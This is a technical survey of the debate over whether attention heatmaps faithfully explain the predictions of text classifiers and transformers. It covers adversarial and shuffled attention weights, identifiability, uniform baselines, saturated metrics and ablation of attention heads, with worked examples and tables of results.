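$$\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 = 1, \qquad 0.1\,\alpha_1 + 2\,\alpha_2 - \alpha_3 = 0.37$$

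Three unknowns and two equations leave one free direction. The solutions without negative weights form a line segment from about (0, 0.457, 0.543) to about (0.858, 0.142, 0). The first endpoint assigns zero weight to the token that originally had 70%, and its JSD from the original weights is 0.35, about half the maximum.

The same count works for longer texts. With $T$ tokens there are $T$ weights, and one equation makes them sum to 1. With $K$ classes the output has $K - 1$ independent probabilities, because these also sum to 1. Generically, that leaves

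$$T - 1 - (K - 1) = T - K$$

free directions. "Generically" means that no equation happens to repeat another; if one does, there is more freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and two classes, so there are 177 directions in which one can change the weights without changing the output at all. Every original weight is positive, so there is always room for at least a small step in each of them.

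The count doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it would be the same for a model whose attention weights ranked every word perfectly. The existence of other weights with the same output is therefore no evidence against a heatmap, and only their distance from the original weights can be informative.

With two classes, attention placed entirely on two tokens can reproduce the final score exactly if one token's own score $s_t$ is above the final score and the other's is below it. The final score is an average of the token scores, so such pairs exist unless all the scores are equal. In a long review, at least one such pair probably had very little weight, and moving all the weight onto it gives a JSD near the maximum.

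This fails if all the tokens on one side are already heavily weighted. Suppose one word has a score of 10 and a weight of 0.7, and every other word has a score of 0. The final score is 7, and only weights that put 0.7 on that word can reproduce it. Only the other 0.3 can be redistributed, so the JSD cannot exceed 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.21. The positive Diabetes records probably resemble this case. In the negative records no word is conclusive, so the weight can go almost anywhere.

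The tolerance of 0.01 also lets the attention weights vary more when the model is confident. If the probability of the predicted class is 0.998, its score before the sigmoid is about 6.2 and can fall to about 4.4 before the probability drops by 0.01.

Shuffling the weights leaves the output unchanged mainly when the tokens' own scores are alike, so that the weights hardly matter. The adversarial search can also find different weights that give the same output when the scores differ a great deal but happen to balance. In the three-token example, the six possible orders of the weights change the output by a median of 0.75, yet the weights (0, 0.457, 0.543) leave it unchanged. The shuffling result is therefore stronger evidence about whether an output depends on its attention weights, even though the adversarial heatmaps look more striking.

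### Long inputs in transformers

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a similar result for self-attention. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if one can work them out uniquely from the head's output. Suppose one adds a change $\delta_j$ to the weight on each position $j$. The head's output at the position in question stays the same if

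$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0, \qquad A_{ij} + \delta_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j$$

If each value vector has $d_v$ entries, the first condition gives $d_v$ equations and the second adds one more. A sequence of $d_s$ tokens therefore leaves at least $d_s - d_v - 1$ free directions if that number is positive. As *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) notes, the base version of BERT has value vectors with 64 entries and takes inputs of up to 512 tokens. At full length, each head has at least 447 free directions for every position that attends.

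This equivalence is stronger than the one in the classifier because the head passes on exactly the same vector, so the rest of the network, however complicated, computes the same thing. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the alternative weights are far from the original ones. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the third condition may allow only tiny changes.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, the raw weights peak sharply on the marker that separates sentences, but the effective weights do not. That peak, one of the most conspicuous features of BERT's heatmaps, therefore contributes nothing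 to those heads' output.

Effective attention is unique, but unlike ordinary attention weights, it can be negative and need not sum to 1. In the three-token example it is about (0.007, 0.148, −0.074), which sums to 0.08 and gives the output 0.37. These numbers are the three values multiplied by a constant, so any other weights with the same output would have the same effective attention.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, tried to fix this by requiring the reduced weights to sum to 1. They argued that attention can then support a counterfactual explanation, because different reduced weights always give a different weighted average. Their proof that the reduced weights are never negative fails in simple cases. For example, with values 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

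Another difficulty is that this method picks the most even of all the weights that sum to 1 and give the same average. In the three-token example it gives (0.333, 0.335, 0.332), and Naim and Asher observed that their weights tend towards uniformity. A reader can learn almost nothing about which token mattered from a nearly uniform heatmap, even if it is the unique answer to a well-defined question.

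### Could the model have computed those weights?

One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's two objections to the counterfactual tests is that the model might never compute the inserted weights itself. A model has to produce the weights for every text with the same parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for weights separately for each text, which gave them far more freedom. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

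Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raised the same objection to the theorem about self-attention. If a head's queries and keys have 64 entries, its matrix of scores has a rank of at most 64, meaning that at most 64 of its rows are linearly independent. They trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative sets of weights that left one head's output unchanged. All of them required a score matrix of higher rank than the head can produce.

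They drew the alternative weights at random, so there may still be others that the head can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that the weights can still be non-unique, but get closer to unique as the keys get shorter. Intuitively, with the keys fixed, a head can change the weights for one position only by changing the entries of that position's query. The query has 64 entries and the output to match also has 64, so there is no obvious freedom left to change the weights while keeping the output the same.

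The objection matters, but if it ruled out all weights inserted by hand, it would also rule out erasing weights, as Serrano and Smith did, because erasure also gives the classifier weights that the attention layer might never compute. A trained model computes only one set of weights for each input, so any test of what would have happened otherwise has to impose a change.

Their other objection was that a second explanation does not refute the first. The three-token example supports this. Under the original weights, the tokens contribute 0.07, 0.40 and −0.10. Under (0, 0.457, 0.543), they contribute 0, 0.91 and −0.54. Both sets add up to 0.37, but the model carried out only the first calculation. A heatmap of the original weights accurately shows the weights used in that calculation, even though different weights give the same result.

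Jain and Wallace had also considered this possibility, and replied that if several explanations are plausible, a model should highlight all of them. The disagreement is partly about what the reader of a heatmap wants to know. A heatmap shows which weights the model used, but not whether the prediction would have been different if the model had attended elsewhere, and it may well mislead a reader who wants to know that.

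Researchers still cite the second objection to defend their heatmaps. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, cites it to defend attention weights over the sentences of a legal case. But the objection shows only that one argument against a heatmap is inconclusive. Showing that the heatmap is faithful requires separate evidence.

### How much do the weights vary anyway?

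Retraining the same model from a different random starting point also changes its attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the recurrent classifier from eight random seeds and measured how far each model's attention weights were from the original's. These distances provide a baseline for judging Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights.

On SST, the attention weights barely changed from seed to seed, so the adversarial weights there are unusual. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied widely between models trained from different seeds, so it is less impressive that a search could change them.

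That second finding weakens Jain and Wallace's test more than it supports attention. If eight equally good models highlight different words in the same record, one model's heatmap doesn't show that its highlighted words were needed for the diagnosis. Each heatmap could still be faithful to its own model, since the models may work differently.

### Training an adversary

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model whose attention weights come from its own parameters. Training pushes this adversary to imitate the original model's outputs on all the training texts while keeping its attention weights away from the original's. For each text $i$ the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

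$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)} = \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}_a^{(i)}, \hat{y}_b^{(i)}\big) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)}\big)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure from which JSD is built, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on different weights.

The table shows two versions of each adversary. The first has the best F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4, and Wiegreffe and Pinter reported it as their main result. The second uses $\lambda = 0.001$ throughout.

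| Dataset | Original F1 | Best adversary: F1 | TVD | JSD | $\lambda = 0.001$: F1 | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter stressed that, for the same change in output, these adversaries' attention weights differ less from the original model's than the weights found by Jain and Wallace's search. In their example, a review containing the words "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on a single word, whereas the trained adversary spread it over several.

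Even so, the results are not very reassuring for anyone who relies on attention heatmaps. On IMDB, the adversary's attention weights differ from the original's by a JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, yet its F1 is slightly higher. Its outputs differ from the original's by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.011 for a model trained only to imitate the original. Diabetes is the only dataset where weights this different clearly reduce performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that most of their curves support the view that attention weights are easy to manipulate, though they thought the earlier tests greatly exaggerated this.

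Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) repeated the experiment on seven single-text datasets in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. On AG News, their adversary kept its accuracy at 0.96 and its outputs within 0.009 of the original's, while the JSD between the two models' attention weights was 0.664. On SNLI and the bAbI questions, they could not make the method produce different weights. This fits the shuffling results for two-text tasks. Free directions exist in these tasks too, and Jain and Wallace found adversarial weights for single SNLI examples, but it seems much harder for one set of parameters to use those directions across a whole dataset.

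A successful adversary is a different model with a different encoder, so it does not prove that the original heatmap was unfaithful. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, compared two ways of pushing attention away from the original weights. Accuracy dropped a lot when they kept the original model's parameters, but not when they trained a new model. They inferred that the new model had probably moved information to other positions, which would justify the shift in its attention. The accuracy drop is hard to reconcile with Jain and Wallace's search, which kept each output within 0.01 of the original, though the two searches may have differed in how strictly they held the output fixed.

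Wen and colleagues found some support for this reading. They grouped the encoder's vectors by attention rank, with the most heavily weighted vectors in one group, the second most heavily weighted in the next, and so on. They estimated how much information each group contained about the model's output. In the original models, higher-ranked groups generally contained more, and this pattern was almost as strong in the adversaries. So the adversaries' attention also tended to go to the informative vectors, although this result is an average over a dataset and not a test of any single heatmap.

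Tutek and Šnajder objected that the adversary has to reproduce the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar weights. Training it on the true labels might have allowed the weights to differ more. They added that a high JSD does not show whether the alternative weights are sensible or perverse, because nobody has marked which words ought to count.

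### Guiding a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test was meant to make that distinction. They replaced the recurrent encoder with a small network that processes each word without its neighbours. They fixed the weights in the network's average for each text and trained the rest. A set of weights should help this model if it picks out words that are useful in themselves. The table gives the F1 scores. The adversarial weights come from the adversaries with $\lambda = 0.001$.

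| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than uniform weights did, and more than the weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary. The adversarial weights did much worse on three datasets, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than no guidance. On Anemia they did as well as the original weights, perhaps because the adversary was closer to the original there.

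Part of the poor Diabetes result may come from the adversary's own weaker performance, since its F1 had already fallen to 0.690. That can't explain IMDB, where the adversary itself scored 0.905 but the simple model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. More likely, the adversary's encoder had moved information about the review onto words that reveal little by themselves, so its weights are useful only with that encoder.

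This limits what the test can establish about faithfulness. It measures whether the heavily weighted words are informative about the task, which is closer to plausibility. If a person highlighted the sentiment words in each review by hand, weights based on those highlights might guide the simple model very well without reflecting how any model works. The recurrent model had also processed the whole text before it computed its weights, so the weights may partly encode its prediction. Conversely, the adversary's weights fail the test even though they may correctly reflect how the adversary works.

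### Where the dispute stands

Jain and Wallace were right that a heatmap alone does not show that the prediction would have changed if the model had attended elsewhere. For single-text classifiers it often would not have changed, and Wiegreffe and Pinter also found with their own adversaries that a trained model can reach nearly the same outputs with very different weights. But the broader conclusion in the title *Attention is not Explanation* does not follow from these tests, because long texts almost automatically allow other weights with the same output, whether or not the original weights rank the words correctly.

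Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned weights carry information about which words matter for the task, and that the per-text search overstates how freely a model could rearrange them. They did not show that the weights are faithful, and they said their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true account of how a model links inputs to outputs.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviews the exchange, describes the debate as still open, and concludes that the conflicting tests leave no guarantee that attention will explain a model on a new task. Evidence from two-text tasks also suggests that whether an output depends on its attention weights varies with the model and the task, so one has to measure it each time. *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis* (Rašajski et al., 2026) has since used this measurement in training,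 by replacing a model's attention weights with random ones and rewarding the model when the difference between the outputs from the original and random weights indicates the correct label.

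## When is a task too easy to show whether attention is faithful?

A task is too easy to show whether attention is faithful if a model does about as well without learned attention weights as with them. If shuffling such a model's attention weights changes nothing, this shows only that the model didn't need them on this task. Attention could still be faithful on tasks where a model has to pick out particular inputs. Shuffling may also change nothing because the input repeats the important information, or because the score is too close to its limit to show the effect.

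### The uniform baseline

In 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked for this problem before running their other experiments. They trained the recurrent classifier again with every attention weight fixed to the same value, so that it used a plain average of the encoder's vectors. The table shows the F1 scores of this uniform baseline and the ordinary model.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Difference |
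|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

On 20 Newsgroups, which has 334 test texts, the difference is about three texts. An article about hockey probably contains so many hockey words that a plain average of the whole article is enough to classify it.

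Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and left the two news datasets out of their remaining experiments. They kept SST as a borderline case, although trained attention improved on uniform attention hardly more there than on 20 Newsgroups. They later defended the choice by pointing out that SST's attention weights barely changed between random seeds. However, the uniform model imitated the original model's outputs on SST better than their trained adversaries did at a similar distance from the original attention weights, which makes SST look less suitable.

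Leaving out the news datasets makes sense if the question is whether attention can ever explain a prediction, but it doesn't make Jain and Wallace's results on those datasets wrong. A news classifier's output depends very little on its attention weights, which matters to anyone using a heatmap to understand that classifier. It would be a mistake to generalise this finding to other tasks.

A model with learned attention can still be sensitive to changes in its weights even when the uniform baseline scores well. Vashishth and colleagues trained one model with uniform weights from the start and imposed them on another that had already learned its own. On IMDB, training with uniform weights lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, but imposing them afterwards lowered it by 6.3. The trained model had come to rely on learned attention, even though the task hardly requires it. On AG News, the drops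 were 0.1 and 0.7 points, so a test would have had almost no effect to detect in either case.

### Tasks that need selection

Vashishth and colleagues ran the same comparison on tasks with two texts and on translation. The scores are per cent accuracy, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

| Dataset | Task | Learned attention | Change if trained with uniform weights | Change if uniform weights imposed later |
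|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | One text | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| IMDB | One text | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| Yelp | One text | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| AG News | One text | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| MultiNLI | Two sentences | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 |
| SNLI | Two sentences | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| CNN | Question and article | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| bAbI, one fact | Question and passage | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 |
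| Multi30k | Translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |
| News Commentary | Translation | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 |

The contrast is large, but the two-text results exaggerate it. In these models, one of the texts can affect the classifier only through the attention weights. With uniform weights, the SNLI model never receives that text and scores 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would give. A fairer baseline would also pass that text's vector directly to the classifier.

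Translation is a cleaner comparison. A translation model trained with uniform weights throughout lost a third of its score on Multi30k, although it still received an average of all the source words and kept track of what it had translated so far. To produce the next word, the model has to find the relevant part of the source sentence, and a constant average can't help with that.

Vashishth and colleagues attributed the difference to the number of texts. They argued that with a single text, attention only acts as a gate that scales each vector by a score computed from that same vector, and concluded that such weights do not reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. But a gate can still determine the output. On Diabetes, a single-text task, uniform weights reduced F1 by 0.069. Vashishth and colleagues also found that shuffling BERT's attention weights substantially hurt its performance on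 a single-text task, though this doesn't show whether BERT could have learned the task without them. The number of texts is therefore only a rough guide to whether a task needs selection.

People can easily miss a misleading heatmap when the task is easy. Vashishth and colleagues showed annotators 200 examples from each of two datasets, half with the original attention weights and half with shuffled ones, and asked whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction.

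| | Top words relevant | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original weights | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB, shuffled weights | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI, original weights | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled weights | 22% | 24% |

Shuffling made most of the IMDB heatmaps meaningless but barely changed the model's accuracy. On bAbI, shuffling ruined both the heatmaps and the predictions.

The same divide may explain why Wen and colleagues could train adversarial attention weights far from the original ones for AG News but not for bAbI or SNLI. But they gave no figures for the failed attempts, so the training method may explain part of the difficulty.

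### Why nothing changes

A flat result, in which altering the weights or inputs leaves the score alone, has three common causes. Each calls for a different check.

| Cause | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No selection needed | An average of all the inputs is enough | The uniform baseline scores as well |
| Interchangeable inputs | Any one of several inputs is enough | Removing one has no effect, but removing all of them does |
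| Saturated metric | The output changes but the score doesn't | Probabilities or raw scores move while accuracy stays the same |

#### No selection needed

In an extreme example, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trained transformers on transitive inference, which requires working out the order of two items from comparisons between other pairs. The task is symmetrical, so concentrating attention on one position can only make the model less certain of the answer, and the trained models' attention weights were almost exactly uniform. Shuffling uniform weights leaves them unchanged, so a shuffling test on this model would show essentially no effect. The weights could still be faithful, because equal weights are the right description if every position matters equally.

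Wen and colleagues found that when attention weights were close together, they less reliably ranked the encoder's vectors by how much information each held about the output. When they changed the softmax to produce more uneven weights, the ranking was at least as good as before in 85 of 99 model settings.

Attention that a model doesn't need can be hard to interpret, as *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) shows. The paper examines a fake-speech detector that combines 13 layers of a speech model using both attention and a plain average, so setting the attention part to zero leaves the plain average in place. Doing this raised the error rate from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed recordings but lowered it from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech.

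Won then removed the layers from the attention part one at a time. For replayed recordings, removing layers with more attention generally did more harm, with a rank correlation of 0.62. For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, and Won concluded that there were no grounds for calling attention faithful there. With only 13 layers, however, a correlation of −0.28 is compatible with anything from about −0.7 to 0.3. Won also measured importance by the rise in errors, so a layer with a strong but harmful influence would count as unimportant. Some layers may have had such an influence on synthetic speech, since removing the attention part improved the results there.

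#### Interchangeable inputs

Long documents often state the same fact in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey result that appears in a chart on page 7, in the text beside it, and in another chart and sentence on page 34. The researchers took questions that models had answered correctly, masked the location that a benchmark listed as the source, and asked again. They then masked every known copy of the fact.

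| Model | Still correct with the listed source masked | Still correct with every known copy masked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

Each figure comes from only 25 to 32 questions, but the drop is large for every model. Anyone who masked only the listed source would have concluded that most of these answers didn't depend on the fact. Yuan and colleagues also note that neither kind of masking can show which copy the model read. So a heatmap that highlights one copy could be correct even if erasing that copy has no effect.

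*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the same problem for components inside a model. If several components are each strong enough to change the output, copying in any one of them from a run with a different answer can flip the output, while removing one from the original run may do nothing. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, the size of either effect does not limit the size of the other.

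One way around this is to keep a single input and hide the rest. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) trained small transformers to look up stored records and added copies of the record that held the answer. Masking one copy changed nothing, but any copy alone was enough to preserve the answer, so keeping one record at a time could identify the copies. The method is weaker for tasks that need several records, because the model may simply repeat the only value left visible.

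#### Saturated metrics

Accuracy counts only whether the right answer comes first. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities to the correct class of three reviews, before and after someone shuffles its attention weights:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Review 2 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Review 3 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Average log-probability | −0.03 | −0.43 |

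The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It is 0 when the model is certain of that answer and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Here the total variation distance between the outputs before and after averages 0.31, which is a large change, but accuracy stays the same because the probability of the correct answer always stays above one half.

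Probabilities can saturate too. If shuffling lowers the classifier's score before the sigmoid from 8 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9933. The total variation distance and the change in log-probability are both about 0.006. Jain and Wallace measured total variation distance, so the small changes they found can't be explained by accuracy being insensitive, but very confident predictions might explain some of them.

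The choice of metric can greatly change the measured effect of removing attention heads. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) removed a group of heads from Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion parameters. The effect was about 2 standard deviations on the loss, which averages over many tokens, and more than 50 on the raw score of the correct token. The paper recommends reporting raw scores, accuracy and loss together. Raw scores can also mislead, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Measuring the gap between the correct token's score and the highest score among the other tokens avoids this problem.

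### Equal scores, different attention

Models that all score near the maximum may still differ in how well their attention identifies the evidence. Allchin gave the small transformers a harder lookup task, in which the question leads to one record, which points to a second, which points to a third that contains the answer. Four models, trained identically except for their random seeds, answered at least 95% of the questions correctly.

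For each of these models, Allchin trained a separate small network to imitate the model's attention at the answer position and choose three of the 32 records. The model then answered using only those three records. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 98% across the four models. When the small networks instead learned from the records known to be necessary, all four models reached at least 99%. The original scores did not show that attention was a good guide in some models and a poor one in others.

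Allchin then made the task harder by shuffling the records and adding two misleading chains of pointers. In a model trained on this version, the records chosen by imitating attention gave 97% accuracy. This suggests that removing easier ways to solve the task can make attention more informative. The evidence is limited, however, because a second model failed to learn the harder task, reaching only 5% accuracy. A good result on the hard task also doesn't show that the heatmap of a model trained on the easy one is faithful.

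### Testing single attention heads

Head ablation can have the same problems, and it is also easy to make a programming error when doing it. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, studied both in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. In the main task, the model received four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to copy the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to find the most important heads and another 100 to check them.

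The programming error is setting a head's output to zero after multiplying by the layer's output matrix. That matrix mixes the heads, so the output has to be set to zero first. Huang found this error in existing code.

An example with two heads shows the difference. Suppose each head outputs one number, 1 and 3, and the layer computes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

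Removing the head that outputs 1 should leave (6, 3), but setting the top entry of the result to zero gives (0, 6). This removes 7 from the top entry, 6 of which came from the other head, and leaves the 3 that the head we meant to remove added to the bottom entry.

In GPT-2 small, the effects measured in the wrong place correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. An ablation can therefore make a head seem unimportant when it never removed that head.

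Huang also compared accuracy with log-probability. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but its average log-probability was −0.83, or a probability of about 0.44 for the correct word. That word nearly always had the highest probability, so its probability could fall a long way before accuracy changed. On simple addition, the model got nothing right, so accuracy could not fall.

Huang therefore ranked the heads by how much removing each one lowered the log-probability of the correct word. On held-out examples, removing one of the top five lowered it by 0.41 on average, which cuts the word's probability by about a third. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the top five. Their average effects were 0.03 and 0.05 respectively, and no random set had as large an effect as the top five.

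These controls show that the chosen heads matter more than most for copying, but not that they specialise in it. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.14, but random sets often showed differences nearly as large (p = 0.078). The evidence was even weaker when Huang repeated the experiment with more examples (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the heads did seem specific to copying. Addition is a poor comparison task, though, because a model that never gets an answer right has no working ability to damage, so changes in the tiny probabilities of the correct answers are hard to interpret.

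### Checking for room to fall

Before altering the attention weights, one should find out how far the score could fall and whether the planned test could detect it.

1. **Find the floor.** Work out what a model would score without using the input.
2. **Train a uniform baseline.** Use several random seeds, so that a small difference from the ordinary model isn't just chance.
3. **Impose uniform weights on the trained model.** This shows whether that particular model depends on its weights, even if the task doesn't require them.
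4. **Make a change that should matter.** In Allchin's simplest task, masking the one record that held the answer changed the model's answer in 98% of examples, while masking another at random never did. If even such a change has no effect, the test can't say anything about attention.
5. **Look for copies.** Remove all the inputs that contain the same information together.
6. **Record a measure that can still move.** Report log-probabilities or raw scores as well as accuracy.

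The floor can change how a difference looks. On Anemia, a classifier that always answers "chronic" would have an F1 of 0.777, because most of the test patients have chronic anemia. Dividing the gain from learned attention by the distance to the floor gives

$$\frac{F_{\text{learned}} - F_{\text{uniform}}}{F_{\text{learned}} - F_{\text{floor}}} = \frac{0.938 - 0.899}{0.938 - 0.777} \approx 0.24$$

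The same calculation gives about 0.16 for Diabetes, 0.05 for SST and 0.01 for AG News. Learned attention therefore accounts for a larger share of the possible improvement on Anemia than on Diabetes, although the raw difference in F1 is smaller on Anemia.

Madsen and colleagues measured the floor by masking every token and retraining the model, so the floor includes what the model can predict from clues such as the length of the text. If the floor is nearly as high as the normal score, their faithfulness score becomes erratic because it divides by the gap between the two. They advise against drawing any conclusion about faithfulness in that case.

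Some tests can still measure faithfulness on a task where learned attention barely beats the uniform baseline. On SST, learned attention improved F1 by only 0.009, but integrated gradients did far better than attention in the masking experiments of Madsen and colleagues. Some words in those sentences clearly mattered more than others, and integrated gradients identified them better, so attention's low score can't be fully explained by the task being easy.

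## How can a model use an input it barely attends to?

An input can affect a prediction in ways its own attention weight doesn't show. Earlier layers may have already moved its information into another position's vector, its value vector may be long enough to make up for a small weight, or it may change how much weight other inputs get. Conversely, in many language models, a token that contributes almost nothing receives a large share of the attention weight.

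### Information in a neighbour's vector

Suppose a review contains the words "not good", with values −3 and 1, and an encoder adds each word's value to the next word's. The vector for "not" is still −3, but the vector for "good" becomes 1 − 3 = −2. If the attention weights are 0.05 and 0.95, the output is

$$0.05 \times (-3) + 0.95 \times (-2) = -2.05$$

"Not" has only 5% of the attention weight. But if we trace each part of the output back to the word it originally came from, "not" contributes −3 and "good" contributes 0.95.

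In general, if the encoder builds each vector as a sum $h_t = \sum_s M_{ts}\, x_s$ of the original word vectors $x_s$, then

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_s \Big(\sum_t \alpha_t M_{ts}\Big) x_s$$

The bracket is the actual weight of word $s$ in the average. In the example it is 1 for "not" and 0.95 for "good". Real encoders are not linear, so $M$ changes from text to text, and a heatmap shows only $\alpha$.

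Mixing also affects the erasure tests. Setting the weight on "not" to zero and rescaling changes the output from −2.05 to −2, so the word looks irrelevant. Deleting the word and rerunning the encoder gives 1, which reverses the decision. This matters for Serrano and Smith's results because they tested only the vectors that enter the attention layer. One of their encoders combines each word with at most two neighbours on either side, so a word can affect the output through the weights on up to five positions. In their recurrent models, it can do so through the weight on any position in the sequence.

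In 2019, Brunner and colleagues measured how far mixing goes in BERT. They computed how sensitive the vector $e_j^{\ell}$ at position $j$ after layer $\ell$ is to each input token $x_i$, and expressed the result as a share:

$$c_{ij}^{\ell} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^{\ell} / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^{\ell} / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

| After layer | Median share of the token at the same position | Positions where another token has a larger share |
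|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The texts averaged 58 tokens, so equal shares would be under 2%, and a position's own token still stands out at the end. But the word that labels a column in a late-layer heatmap typically accounts for only about a tenth of that vector's sensitivity. Most of the rest came from nearby words, though the share from distant words grew in the later layers.

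Brunner and colleagues also found that most last-layer vectors can still be matched to their own input tokens. After a learned linear transformation, 93% were closer to their own token than to any other token in the same text. The two findings are compatible, because a vector can be matched to its word and still carry a lot of other information. Picking the right word out of about 58 is also a fairly easy test. The shares measure the response to tiny changes in the input, which may differ from the effect of removing a word. Neither figure shows whether a particular head uses a vector for its own word or for the information added to it.

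### Long value vectors

As the three-token example showed, a large value can make up for a small weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, applied the same arithmetic to transformers. They wrote a head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

They proposed measuring the length of the product, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. Here $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the head's value and output matrices transform it.

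In a test on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages, the standard deviation of the length of $f(x)$ in an average head was 22% of its mean, so the correction is moderate for most tokens. In the most variable head, though, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so a weight of 0.05 on the longest vector adds more than a weight of 0.6 on the shortest.

The correction matters most for punctuation and the markers that BERT's input format requires. These tokens get very large weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the tokens generally contributed little. The table shows the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed vector.

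| Token | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Marker that separates passages | −0.69 |
| Marker at the start of the input | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The separator's weight is typically large where its vector is short, so the two largely cancel. The peak on the separator also disappears in the effective attention of Brunner and colleagues, but the new measure works for texts of any length.

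Common words tend to have short vectors too. The rarer a word was in BERT's training data, the longer its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), but its attention weight was almost unrelated to its rarity (0.06). A heatmap might therefore show equal weights for a rare name and the word "the", even though the name contributes much more.

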